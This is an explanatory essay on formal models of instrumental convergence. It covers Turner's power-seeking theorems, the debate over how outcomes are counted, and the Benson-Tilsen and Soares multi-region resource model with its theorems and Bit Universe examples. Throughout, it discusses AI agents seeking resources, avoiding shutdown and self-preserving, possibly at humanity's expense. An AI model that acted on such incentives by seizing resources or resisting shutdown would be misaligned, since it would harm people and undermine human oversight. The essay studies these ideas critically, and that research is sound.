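# Resource-based models of instrumental convergence and the problem of individuating outcomes

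## Instrumental convergence and the problem of counting outcomes

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. A program that calculates digits of pi and a program that manufactures paperclips could both use more computers, more energy and more time without interruption. The claim is central to discussions of advanced artificial intelligence because it would allow some prediction of how a system will behave when nobody knows its goals, and because some of the predicted means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, could bring the system into conflict with people.

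Researchers have tried to formalise the claim of instrumental convergence in two ways. Some count the outcomes that each choice leaves reachable, and argue that most goals favour the choice that leaves more of them. Others start from resources such as energy, matter or money, which let an agent do more, whatever its goals. A well-known difficulty with counting is that the number of outcomes depends on how much detail is used to describe the world. The main question here is whether resource-based models avoid this difficulty.

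### Final goals and common means

An agent values a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. Decision theorists usually represent final goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the act with the highest total. A utility function can assign high numbers to any kind of outcome, including one in which the grains of sand on a beach have been accurately counted.

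Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." He argues that goal-seeking systems will try to improve themselves, that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will then protect those functions from modification. He also derives drives to protect themselves, acquire resources, and use those resources efficiently.

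Later work tends to quote the formulation in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that attaining several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests a psychological pull. For example, nobody would normally speak of a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves many human ends.

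Bostrom argues that an agent would have a use for far more resources than it needs to keep itself running, because with mature technology, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to build computers for planning the planet's use and defences to protect it. An agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could use further resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. But Bostrom says the paperclip agent would keep acquiring resources only if doing so had no relevant drawback. Agents without an easy way to expand may not find expansion worthwhile, and the presence of rivals complicates the reasoning in ways he considers poorly understood.

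Neither author offers a measure of how many goals count as "a wide range". Several researchers have since tried to supply one or to test the thesis formally. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, groups a number of these results as power-seeking theorems. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers an agent whose desires are selected at random and finds, among other things, a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power.

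### Most goals favour the larger set

The best-known counting argument uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. The model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the agent's action. It is called "Markov" because the earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A discount rate between 0 and 1 multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed, so at a rate near 1 the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

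Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, hold the states, actions and probabilities fixed and let the reward function vary. The reward function plays the part of the final goal, so the question becomes which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They also define the power of a state, roughly as how well an agent starting there can do on average across many reward functions:

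POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward the agent collects from state s if it acts optimally, and γ is the discount rate. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state, one the agent can never leave, then has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

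The word "most" needs a definition too, since there are infinitely many reward functions. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is better than the alternative under at least as many reassignments as it is worse. Suppose going left leads to one final outcome, and going right lets the agent choose between two. If an assignment makes left strictly better, swapping the left outcome's reward with that of one outcome on the right, the same one each time, makes right strictly better. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so right is better under at least as many assignments as left is. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, right is better in four of the six assignments, those that put the 3 on the right.

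Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run behaviours, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one after some states swap labels. In their Pac-Man example, being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state with no way out, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run behaviours available. With the same maze and ghosts, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score. The same reasoning applies wherever shutdown is a terminal state.

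The definition of "most" gives every reassignment equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some reward functions than others. The theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but Turner and Tadepalli later obtained related results for a range of decision-making that need not be optimal. In the earlier paper, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will accumulate resources, which was one of the original examples of a convergent means.

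### The same choice in finer detail

In the choice between left and right, the probability that the agent goes right depends on how the outcomes are described. Suppose the utilities of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and two of the three lie on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 2/3.

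A finer description of the left side can turn its one outcome into four, for example by recording which of four positions an object ends up in. If the agent can choose among the four, and each has its own independent utility, only two of the six outcomes are on the right, and the probability of going right falls to 1/3. More generally, if the left contains k outcomes, the probability is 2/(2 + k), so a sufficiently fine description can bring it as close to zero as one likes, even if the physical situation stays the same.

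This example relies on two assumptions. The first is that the agent can steer towards whichever of the four outcomes it prefers. If chance decided among them, going left would be worth the average of the four utilities, and simply counting outcomes would no longer give the answer. The second is that goals distinguish the four outcomes. An agent that assigned them all the same utility would face the original choice between one outcome and two, and would still go right with probability 2/3. The dispute over individuation, or when two situations count as the same outcome, is therefore partly a dispute about which differences goals can be sensitive to.

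### The unread log

A commenter named Ofer raised the problem in a discussion of Turner's work. In his example, a student writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller includes the blog's content in the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, because the blog will differ. With two possible actions at each of three steps, the eight possible sequences lead to eight different final states, and four of them remain reachable whichever action the student takes first. The diagram of states becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, all the positions the student could occupy at a given step have the same power, and no action is optimal for more reward functions than any other. Including the blog makes this what Gallow would call a grand-world decision, one whose outcomes record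 which act the agent chose.

Ofer accepted that the argument does not apply where an agent can lose its ability to influence the world, since the tree then stops branching equally. But it can be unclear whether a problem is of that kind. One of his examples is a sales chatbot whose state consists of all the text in a conversation. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, every position has equal power. Somebody therefore has to decide what the state includes before the theorems can be applied.

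Turner replied in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He wrote that he had once agreed that the results rest on subjective modelling choices, but had come to think this was wrong. Anyone who trains an agent has to give it some encoding of observations, such as camera images or game screens, and some encoding of actions, such as numbers sent to a motor. If the agent's next observation depends only on its present observation and latest action, these encodings and the environment together determine the Markov decision process. Turner therefore treats the suggestion that Pac-Man's "game over" state is five googolplex different states as a claim about the encoding, and calls it "both falsifiable and false." He accepts that if it were true, reward functions could distinguish all those ways of dying, and optimal policies would tend to head for the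 ghost.

Adam Shimi, another participant, agreed with the conclusion but objected that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of interface. If Pac-Man were encoded with just three states, for the start, being caught, and surviving indefinitely, avoiding the ghost would no longer count as seeking power. Shimi thought practical pressures narrow the options. Designers want a model simple enough to use and detailed enough for the agent to perform well, and the models that meet both demands may be similar enough to give the same results about power. Turner answered that he had never claimed there was a single correct encoding. For a given environment, he considers the encodings designers might actually supply, assigns to each a distribution of reward functions they might specify, and sees what the theorems predict. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference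 in practice, but did not claim that it would.

I think Turner's reply is right about systems that someone has built or is about to build. A trained agent's states, like its wiring, are features of the system, so observers can't redefine them to suit their argument.

But the reply still makes the result depend on a description that the designer chooses. If a programmer gave the Pac-Man agent a record of all its past moves alongside the screen, the set of states would change even though the maze and the ghosts stayed the same. Bostrom's thesis also concerns agents that nobody has designed yet, which have no encoding to consult.

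The rest of the exchange between Turner and Ofer suggests that agreeing on how to define states would not settle their disagreement. Ofer imagined a state that records the location of every atom in an Earth-like world, and a chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays. Such an agent might do best by taking control of most of the world's computers. Turner replied that convergence requires most reward functions to have this incentive, not just one, and that most do not in a world where every sequence of actions leads to its own state. Ofer answered that reward functions should not be sampled uniformly, because simpler ones deserve more weight. By this point the two largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about which goals to count and how much weight to give them.

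Resource-based models offer a way to argue for convergence from what resources make possible, without such a count. Bostrom argues for acquiring energy without mentioning the number of outcomes. Energy is useful because it can run a computer, drive a factory or launch a probe. If an agent can leave unwanted energy unused without penalty, then with ten units it can do everything it could have done with nine, however finely one describes the results. In the multi-region model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent gains resources in some parts of the world and spends them in others. Turner's introductory post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, cites their work as suggesting that the vast majority of utility functions give an agent reason to exert a lot of control over the future.

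## The multi-region model of an agent that gains and spends resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built their model partly to answer people who expect powerful AI systems to leave humanity alone, such as Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so plentiful that these systems would have no incentive to compete with people for them. To assess this argument, they needed a model in which an agent can care about only some parts of the world but still have a use for resources from the rest.

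Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein, and expected their theorems to look trivial to readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit where Soares was then executive director, pointed out in its announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), that such models assume little about how an AI system is built. The models do assume a good deal about the world the system acts in. Tarsney objects that results which depend on discrete regions, and on particular rules for allocating and regenerating resources, give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that most other power-seeking theorems build instead on the work of Turner and colleagues.

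### Regions, actions and tokens

The universe has n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ from a set Sᵢ of possible states, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ from a set Aᵢ. It acts in every region at every step. A transition function Tᵢ takes the action and the present state and gives the region's next state:

Tᵢ : Aᵢ × Sᵢ → Sᵢ

Chance plays no part, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. All the sets are finite.

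Every region has an action called HALT. Benson-Tilsen and Soares guarantee only that HALT is always available, even to an agent with no resources. They do not say that a region stays the same under HALT, so a forest could grow or a building decay while the agent halts there. The agent ends its activity by choosing HALT in every region at once.

Resources form a set R, whose members can be thought of as tokens. At time t the agent has some of these tokens, which make up its stock R(t). It divides as much of the stock as it likes among the regions, and Rᵢ(t) is the share that goes to region i. The shares cannot overlap, so each token can be used in only one region at a time.

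The allocation determines what the agent can do. If it allocates a set of tokens X to region i, it must choose from Aᵢ(X), a subset of all the actions in Aᵢ. Afterwards each region returns some tokens, and a resource transition function TRᵢ determines which ones from the tokens allocated, the action and the region's state. The next stock consists of the tokens the agent left unallocated, together with everything the regions return:

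R(t+1) = [R(t) − (R₁(t) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(t))] ∪ TR₁(R₁(t), a₁(t), s₁(t)) ∪ … ∪ TRₙ(Rₙ(t), aₙ(t), sₙ(t))

An action can therefore use up tokens, return them, or produce new ones.

A strategy is a complete list of allocations and actions from the first step to the last. It is feasible if the agent never allocates a token it doesn't have and never takes an action that its allocation doesn't permit. The utility function adds up a separate term for each region:

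U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, so the agent adopts whichever feasible strategy leads to the one with the highest utility. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ gives every state of that region the same value. Tokens do not appear in the utility function, so the agent never wants them for their own sake, and any left at the end are worth nothing to it.

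### A hill and a yard

Suppose region 1 is a hill and region 2 is a yard. The hill's state is the number of loads of metal left in it, initially two. The yard's state is the number of bells standing in it, initially one. There are three possible tokens, a drill d and two loads of metal, m₁ and m₂, and the agent starts with none of them. Besides HALT, it has three actions:

- MINE, on the hill, requires the drill. It removes one load of metal and returns the drill together with a metal token, m₁ the first time and m₂ the second.
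- MELT, in the yard, requires no tokens. It turns one bell into a drill.
- CAST, in the yard, requires a metal token. It uses up the token and adds two bells.

In this example, HALT leaves a region unchanged and returns any tokens the agent put there. The available actions depend on the tokens, not on the region's state, so the agent can mine an empty hill, but doing so yields nothing.

The agent's utility is the number of bells, and it is indifferent to the hill. It has three steps before it must stop. This is its best strategy:

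| Time | Loads in the hill | Bells in the yard | Stock | Allocation | Action on the hill | Action in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | empty | none | HALT | MELT |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | d | d to the hill | MINE | HALT |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | d, m₁ | m₁ to the yard | HALT | CAST |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | d | none | HALT | HALT |

At time 1 the agent allocates its whole stock to the hill. The hill returns {d, m₁} and the yard returns nothing, so the new stock is ∅ ∪ {d, m₁} ∪ ∅, where ∅ is the empty set. At time 2 the agent leaves the drill unallocated, so it carries over, while CAST uses up the metal. The stock becomes {d} ∪ ∅ ∪ ∅.

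The final utility is 2, compared with 1 if the agent had halted throughout. It can't do better in three steps, because it needs a drill before it can mine and metal before it can cast. It could also get 2 by mining the second load at time 2, since the resulting useless token and empty hill don't affect its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which of several best strategies the agent picks. Their theorems concern the whole set of best strategies, and in particular whether these include taking resources from a region like the hill.

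Because the stock is a set, it cannot contain the same token twice. An agent that melted two bells, one after the other, would still have one drill, since {d} ∪ {d} = {d}. A modeller who wants two drills has to define two tokens and a yard whose state records which one the agent gets next. The stock can only ever contain tokens the modeller listed at the start.

### The final state and the running total

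Some later descriptions of the model change what the agent maximises. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* restates the model with an agent that maximises the sum of its utility over all time steps. Tarsney includes it among theorems about agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards over time. In the original, utility depends only on the final state and is not discounted.

The difference can change what the agent does. In the example, the number of bells at times 0 to 3 is 1, 0, 0 and 2, for a total of 3. Halting throughout keeps one bell at all four times, for a total of 4. An agent that added up its utility over time would therefore leave both the bell and the hill alone. With one more step, the two versions would agree again. The agent could mine the second load while casting the first, and finish with four bells and a total of 7, compared with 5 for halting.

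A utility function over final states can still depend on earlier events if the states record them. If the yard's state included a running total of the bells at each step, an agent that valued this total would behave as in Thorstad's version. The original model can therefore reproduce the restated one for a fixed number of steps, but only with a more detailed description of the yard.

### Technology and space travel

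Benson-Tilsen and Soares let resources include more than matter and energy. They represent a technology by actions that require tokens for that technology and exchange some resources for others. For example, the agent can mine only when it allocates the drill to the hill, and it gets the drill back afterwards.

A drill suits the model because it can be in only one place at a time, just as a token can serve only one region per step. A technique such as copper smelting fits less easily because people who know it can use it at every site at once. The modeller would have to give the agent a separate copy of the technique for each region.

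The model represents space travel by making the agent's actions in a distant region ineffective until the agent has obtained and spent the necessary tokens, such as a spacecraft and its fuel. Spending them might switch the region into a "reached" state, in which the agent's actions there begin to have effects. Space travel is a convergent means in this model because an agent that reaches more regions can either rearrange them to suit its goals or use their resources elsewhere.

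### Why a larger stock is never worse

Resources are worth having in this model largely because an agent keeps any tokens it doesn't allocate. Suppose two agents face the same world, and one has all the other's tokens plus some extra. The richer agent can copy every allocation and action of the poorer one and leave the extra tokens unallocated. The regions then pass through the same states and return the same tokens. At the next step the richer agent still has everything the poorer one has, so it can keep copying and reach any final state that the poorer agent can reach. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action" and so are "never detrimental".

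In economics, free disposal is the assumption that one can get rid of unwanted goods at no cost. The multi-region model assumes slightly more, since the agent can also keep them at no cost in case they become useful. The model does not require that putting more tokens into a region makes more actions possible there, because the agent could allocate fewer if extra tokens got in the way.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a more general version of the result. If every option in one set also belongs to a second set, and keeps its value there without extra expenditure, the best attainable expected value in the second set is at least as high as in the first. It may be no higher, because the added options may be useless. The paper also includes the caveat that acquiring resources in practice can take time, change the environment or provoke responses that reduce their value.

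The multi-region model can include what an agent gives up to acquire a resource. In the example, the agent spends a step and a bell to get its drill. But the model leaves out the burden of owning the resource afterwards. Tokens don't decay, nobody has to guard them, and no rival can take them. Real goods can burden their owners. For example, operators of large power plants sometimes pay customers to take surplus electricity, because shutting a plant down and restarting it would cost even more.

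Owning more can also be a disadvantage when other people respond to it. In one example from economics, Alice brings 20 units of one good to a market, and Bob brings 10 units of another. After trading, Alice has 4 units of her own good and 2 of Bob's. If she destroys half her goods first, the terms of trade shift in her favour and she ends up with 5 units of each. In the multi-region model, a region responds only to what the agent allocates to it, so Alice could hold back 10 units instead of destroying them, make the same trade with the rest, and still have the 10 units afterwards.

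### Regions linked only by the stock

Each region's next state depends only on its own present state and the agent's action there. So mining on the hill can't cover the bells in dust, and people living in one region can't react to what the agent does in another. A token from the hill can be used in the yard at the next step, however far apart they are. The utility function adds up one term per region, so an agent can't, for instance, value having the same number of bells in two different yards.

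Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the world this way so that an agent can have an instrumental interest in a region without valuing anything about it for its own sake. They concede that independent regions are "not entirely realistic". Physical influences spread between neighbouring places, and regions have no natural boundaries.

Researchers in operations research use a similar structure for problems such as machine maintenance, online advertising and health care. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (Wu, Zurek and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of Markov decision processes that change state independently and whose rewards add up. The processes are linked only by budgets, which limit the total resources that the chosen actions can use at each step. Each process has an action that never uses any resources, similar to HALT for an agent with no tokens.

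In the model that Wu and colleagues use, however, the budget limits are constant. If one of the processes always gave the same reward, an agent would lose nothing by always choosing the free action there. In the multi-region model, the agent's current actions determine its later stock of resources, so it can have a reason to act in a region whose state it doesn't care about.

### Perfect foresight

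The agent picks the best of all feasible strategies, so it has to know how every region will respond to every action. It chooses its whole sequence of actions at the start and learns nothing along the way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it "more or less omniscient". They think the model is still informative about imperfect systems. If an ideal maximiser would find a way to strip a region of its resources, they expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser to do the same if it could work out how. But they accept that the model is not suited to showing when a system with limited abilities would begin to behave like this.

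By assuming perfect foresight, the model also leaves out some of the means that Bostrom lists. An agent that already knows every consequence of its actions has no use for better reasoning. The authors expect that a model of agents with limited abilities might show incentives to acquire computing power, to learn logical truths that are hard to compute, and to become more rational.

### An agent outside its world

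The agent and its stock of resources are outside all the regions. When the agent mines the hill, the metal leaves the hill and is added to the stock, which has no location. Nothing that happens in a region can injure the agent or change its goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model gives the agent "special status in the laws of physics", and they would prefer one in which the agent is part of its environment.

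This separation is common in formal work on agents. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the problems that arise without it. An agent that is part of the world has to reason with a model smaller than that world and treat itself as a physical thing whose parts can be modified. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concerns the same problem in AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI treats its environment as something it can observe and influence but that cannot overwrite the way it makes decisions, much as a person treats a video game.

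The separation may be a tolerable simplification for resource acquisition, but it is a bigger problem for self-preservation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing death by a rule that the agent permanently loses every action that has an effect if certain regions enter certain states. They suggest representing computing power by an agent that can normally act only once every hundred turns, but more often if it acquires certain resources. They call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc".

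The rule for death is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. A region can use up only the tokens the agent allocates to it, so a disaster in one region can't directly take away the agent's options in the others. The paper nevertheless concludes that powerful AI systems are likely to have incentives both to preserve themselves and to amass resources. Its model supports the claim about resources much more directly.

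## What the multi-region theorems prove

A lemma and three theorems support the claim about resources. They concern a region like the hill in the example, which matters little or not at all to the agent but contains resources it could use elsewhere. The theorems show that an ideal agent may take something from such a region, that it must do so if this improves the outcome elsewhere, and that this can hold even if the agent cares somewhat about the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also draw broader conclusions about whether powerful AI systems would seize everything, trade with humans or leave them alone, but these conclusions need further premises.

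### Plans that return what they use

A null action returns no token that the agent did not put in. If the agent allocates the tokens Rᵢ to region i, which is in state sᵢ, the action aᵢ is null when

TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ

Every other action is non-null. In the example, MINE is non-null as long as the hill still has metal. CAST is null because it uses up metal and returns nothing. A null action can be worth taking for its effect on its own region, as CAST is, but it produces nothing the agent can use in other regions.

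An action preserves resources if it returns every token the agent put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. Mining the hill is a cheap lunch because the agent gets the drill back along with a load of metal. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no tokens. If the agent could collect loose metal from the hill without a drill, that would be a free lunch.

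Even a cheap lunch ties up tokens while the agent is using them. Suppose the lunch needs the tokens Pᵢ(t) at time t. It is compatible with a strategy for the other regions if that strategy never needs those tokens at the same time:

Pᵢ(t) ⊆ R(t) − ⋃ Rⱼ(t)

Here the union covers every region j other than i. If the yard needed the drill at time 1, mining at time 1 would be incompatible with the plan for the yard.

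The formal definition of a cheap lunch is narrower than the idea behind it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares want to capture actions that "pay for themselves", such as building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. But the definition requires each action to return its inputs by the end of the same step, so panels that take several steps to return the energy used to make them don't qualify. Strictly, a pump that burns one barrel of oil to raise ten doesn't qualify either, because the burned barrel is gone, unless the modeller treats one of the new barrels as the same token as the old one.

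### Permission to take

Lemma 1 shows that an agent loses no utility by following a compatible cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to. Suppose the agent has a feasible strategy b that takes only null actions in region i, and that a cheap lunch in region i is compatible with b. Let b′ be the strategy that follows the cheap lunch in region i and b everywhere else. Then b′ is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region i, U(b′) = U(b).

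The proof uses the same copying argument that shows that a larger stock is never worse. The lunch uses only tokens that b doesn't need in other regions, and it returns all of them at the end of each step. The agent's stock under b′ therefore always contains everything it would have had under b, so it can copy b in all the other regions, which end in the same states as under b. Region i may end in a different state, but the agent is indifferent to it.

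Theorem 1 follows almost immediately from Lemma 1. If an agent is indifferent to region i and has an optimal strategy compatible with a cheap lunch there, then it has an optimal strategy with a non-null action in that region. Either the original strategy already includes such an action, or Lemma 1 provides an equally good strategy that does. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if region i has one, the conclusion holds whatever the agent values in the other regions.

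Benson-Tilsen and Soares present this as a warning that interference is hard to rule out. To be sure that the agent will leave region i alone, one would at least have to check that no plan there is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will interfere, because the agent may do equally well by leaving the region alone. In that case, even a tiny extra preference for doing so would break the tie.

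The paper's informal argument makes the stronger claim that an agent will take any action that increases its stock unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. But in the example, the agent's utility is 2 whether or not it mines the second load, so the model does not imply that it will.

### When taking is necessary

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent can't do equally well without the region's resources. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions using no tokens from region i. Suppose there is a plan p for the other regions and a cheap lunch in region i such that:

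- the cheap lunch is compatible with p
- the cheap lunch produces the additional tokens that p needs
- U(p) > u

If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy then includes at least one non-null action there.

To prove this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares first combine p with the cheap lunch, which gives a total utility of U(p) + uᵢ, where uᵢ is the constant value that the agent gives to every state of region i. They then consider any strategy that takes only null actions in region i. Such a strategy gets no new tokens there, so the agent could carry out the rest of it without using region i. The strategy's utility is therefore at most u + uᵢ, which is less than U(p) + uᵢ, so it isn't optimal.

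In the example, the agent can finish with one bell if it doesn't use the hill's metal and two if it does, so u = 1 and U(p) = 2. The theorem correctly implies that every best strategy takes something from the hill.

The agent benefits only because the extra tokens let it do something different in the other regions. Thorstad's restatement of Theorem 2 rules this out, because it keeps the plan for the other regions the same with and without the cheap lunch. An agent that is indifferent to region i must then get the same utility either way, so the restated condition can never hold.

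Theorem 3 allows the agent to care about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in value between the best and worst states of the region, according to the agent's own utility function. The other conditions stay the same, but the gain elsewhere must now exceed this difference:

U(p) > u + Δuᵢ

Every optimal strategy then still includes a non-null action in region i. The proof shows that even if taking resources leaves the region in its worst state, and not taking them would have left it in its best, the agent gains more elsewhere than it loses in the region.

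This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the agent in the example also values each load of metal left in the hill at v. The hill can contain zero, one or two loads, so Δuᵢ = 2v, and Theorem 3 guarantees mining when 2 > 1 + 2v, or v < 1/2. But the agent needs to mine only one load, so it compares 2 + v with 1 + 2v and mines whenever v < 1. The theorem doesn't cover the cases where 1/2 ≤ v < 1 because it allows for the plan ruining the whole region.

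### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, permanently turning a 0 or a 1 into an X and gaining one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent gives each region i a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

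Suppose there are two regions with four bits each. Region h contains four 1s and has weight wₕ, and region a contains four 0s and has weight wₐ. The agent starts with no energy and has plenty of time. If it leaves h alone, it can burn two of the 0s in region a and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all of h, it has enough energy to turn all four 0s into 1s. It can also burn half of h:

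| Bits burned in h | Bits burned in a | Final number of 1s in a | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2wₐ + 4wₕ |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3wₐ + 2wₕ |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4wₐ |

Burning an odd number of bits in h never helps. Each additional 1 in region a requires two bits from h: one to save a bit the agent would otherwise have burned in a, and another to turn that bit into a 1. The agent gains wₐ and loses 2wₕ, so it burns all of h when wₕ < wₐ/2 and none of it when wₕ > wₐ/2. With wₐ = 10 and wₕ = 4, for example, burning h gives 40 and leaving it alone gives 36. If wₕ rises to 6, burning h still gives 40, but leaving it alone gives 44.

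Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. The agent can get at most u = 2wₐ outside h without using h's energy. With that energy it can get U(p) = 4wₐ, and the difference between the best and worst states of h is 4wₕ. The condition is therefore 4wₐ > 2wₐ + 4wₕ, or wₕ < wₐ/2. The theorem is exact here because h starts in its best state and burning all of h leaves it in its worst.

The threshold depends on what the agent can use as fuel. In Thorstad's version of the Bit Universe, the agent can burn only 1s. Region a then provides no energy, so leaving h alone yields 4wₕ in the final state and burning h yields 4wₐ. If outcomes are judged by the final state, the agent burns h whenever wₕ < wₐ, a threshold twice as high as before.

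The weights alone don't determine what the agent will burn. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a case where region a contains one 1, regions b and c each contain one 0, and the weights increase in the order a, c, b. If these weights are 1, 2 and 3, burning the 1 in region a to improve region b gives a utility of 3. Burning the 0 in region c instead gives 4, because the agent keeps the 1 in region a. The agent therefore burns the bit in region c, even though it values that region more than region a, because the 0 there contributed nothing.

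For an agent that is indifferent to h but values 1s in all the other regions, Benson-Tilsen and Soares obtain a much stronger result than their theorems give. If the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one. A strategy that left two could be improved. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could have burned one of the two bits to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burned at least one bit elsewhere for energy. It could have burned one of the two bits in h instead, and used the other, if necessary, to turn the spared bit into a 1.

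This argument assumes that the agent doesn't start with a large stock of energy and doesn't run out of time. In the example, suppose the agent is indifferent to h and has only two steps. It can burn one 0 in region a, then use the energy to turn another 0 into a 1. Burning h wouldn't help, because the agent can change only one bit per region at each step.

An agent that cares about h and has enough time leaves at most one 0 there, because with more 0s it could burn one and turn another into a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that whatever the agent values, "it does not leave region h alone." The worked example contradicts this, because the agent leaves all four 1s in h unchanged when wₕ > wₐ/2.

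But h is safe in this case only because it is already in the state the agent likes best. If people lived in h and wanted two of its bits to stay 0, an agent with wₕ > wₐ would turn both into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect real human preferences to be violated in a similar way because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. The Bit Universe shows what would follow from that assumption but provides no evidence for it.

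### One resource or all of them

In their introduction, Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they will argue that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that an agent will take at least one non-null action. Suppose the hill held a thousand loads of metal, but the yard had room for only two bells. An agent following any of the best strategies would mine the hill at least once, but under some of them it would leave 999 loads in the ground.

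A non-null action doesn't have to damage the region either. The model uses one function for the tokens a region returns and another for the region's next state, so an action can yield a new token without changing the region. Filling a bottle from a large river and copying a book are close to this in practice. Theorem 2 applies to these actions as much as to strip-mining.

The Bit Universe gives a near-total result because the agent always has a use for more energy. Suppose region a contained three 1s and one 0. An agent with a positive wₕ smaller than wₐ would burn one bit in h, use the energy to turn the 0 into a 1, and stop. It would leave three-quarters of h intact, because burning more would only lower its utility. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad similarly distinguishes between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently.

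Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, offers one way to close this gap. He suspects that present training methods would produce utility functions with many separate parts, and that at least one part could probably always be improved a little by using more energy. An agent with such a goal would have a use for all the sunlight. In the Bit Universe, this amounts to assuming that there is always another 0 somewhere. This assumption about the goals AI systems will have is neither part of the theorems nor implied by them.

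### Why abundance elsewhere may not protect Earth

Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argues that AI systems will have no reason for violence against humans, because humans can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, while AI systems will have the whole universe to expand into. He expects them to "leave the Earth, and never look back," and compares this with how nearly all humans left the East African Rift Valley and few want to return.

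Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that more plentiful resources elsewhere don't show that an AI system indifferent to humans would leave them alone. The agent in their model acts in every region at every step, so it doesn't have to choose between Earth and the asteroid belt. It will take resources from both if adding Earth helps it achieve its goals. To show that it would leave humans alone, one would have to argue that Earth's resources are worth less to it than what it would use up in taking them. MIRI's announcement includes the same condition, that the resources have to be more useful than what is used up in extracting them.

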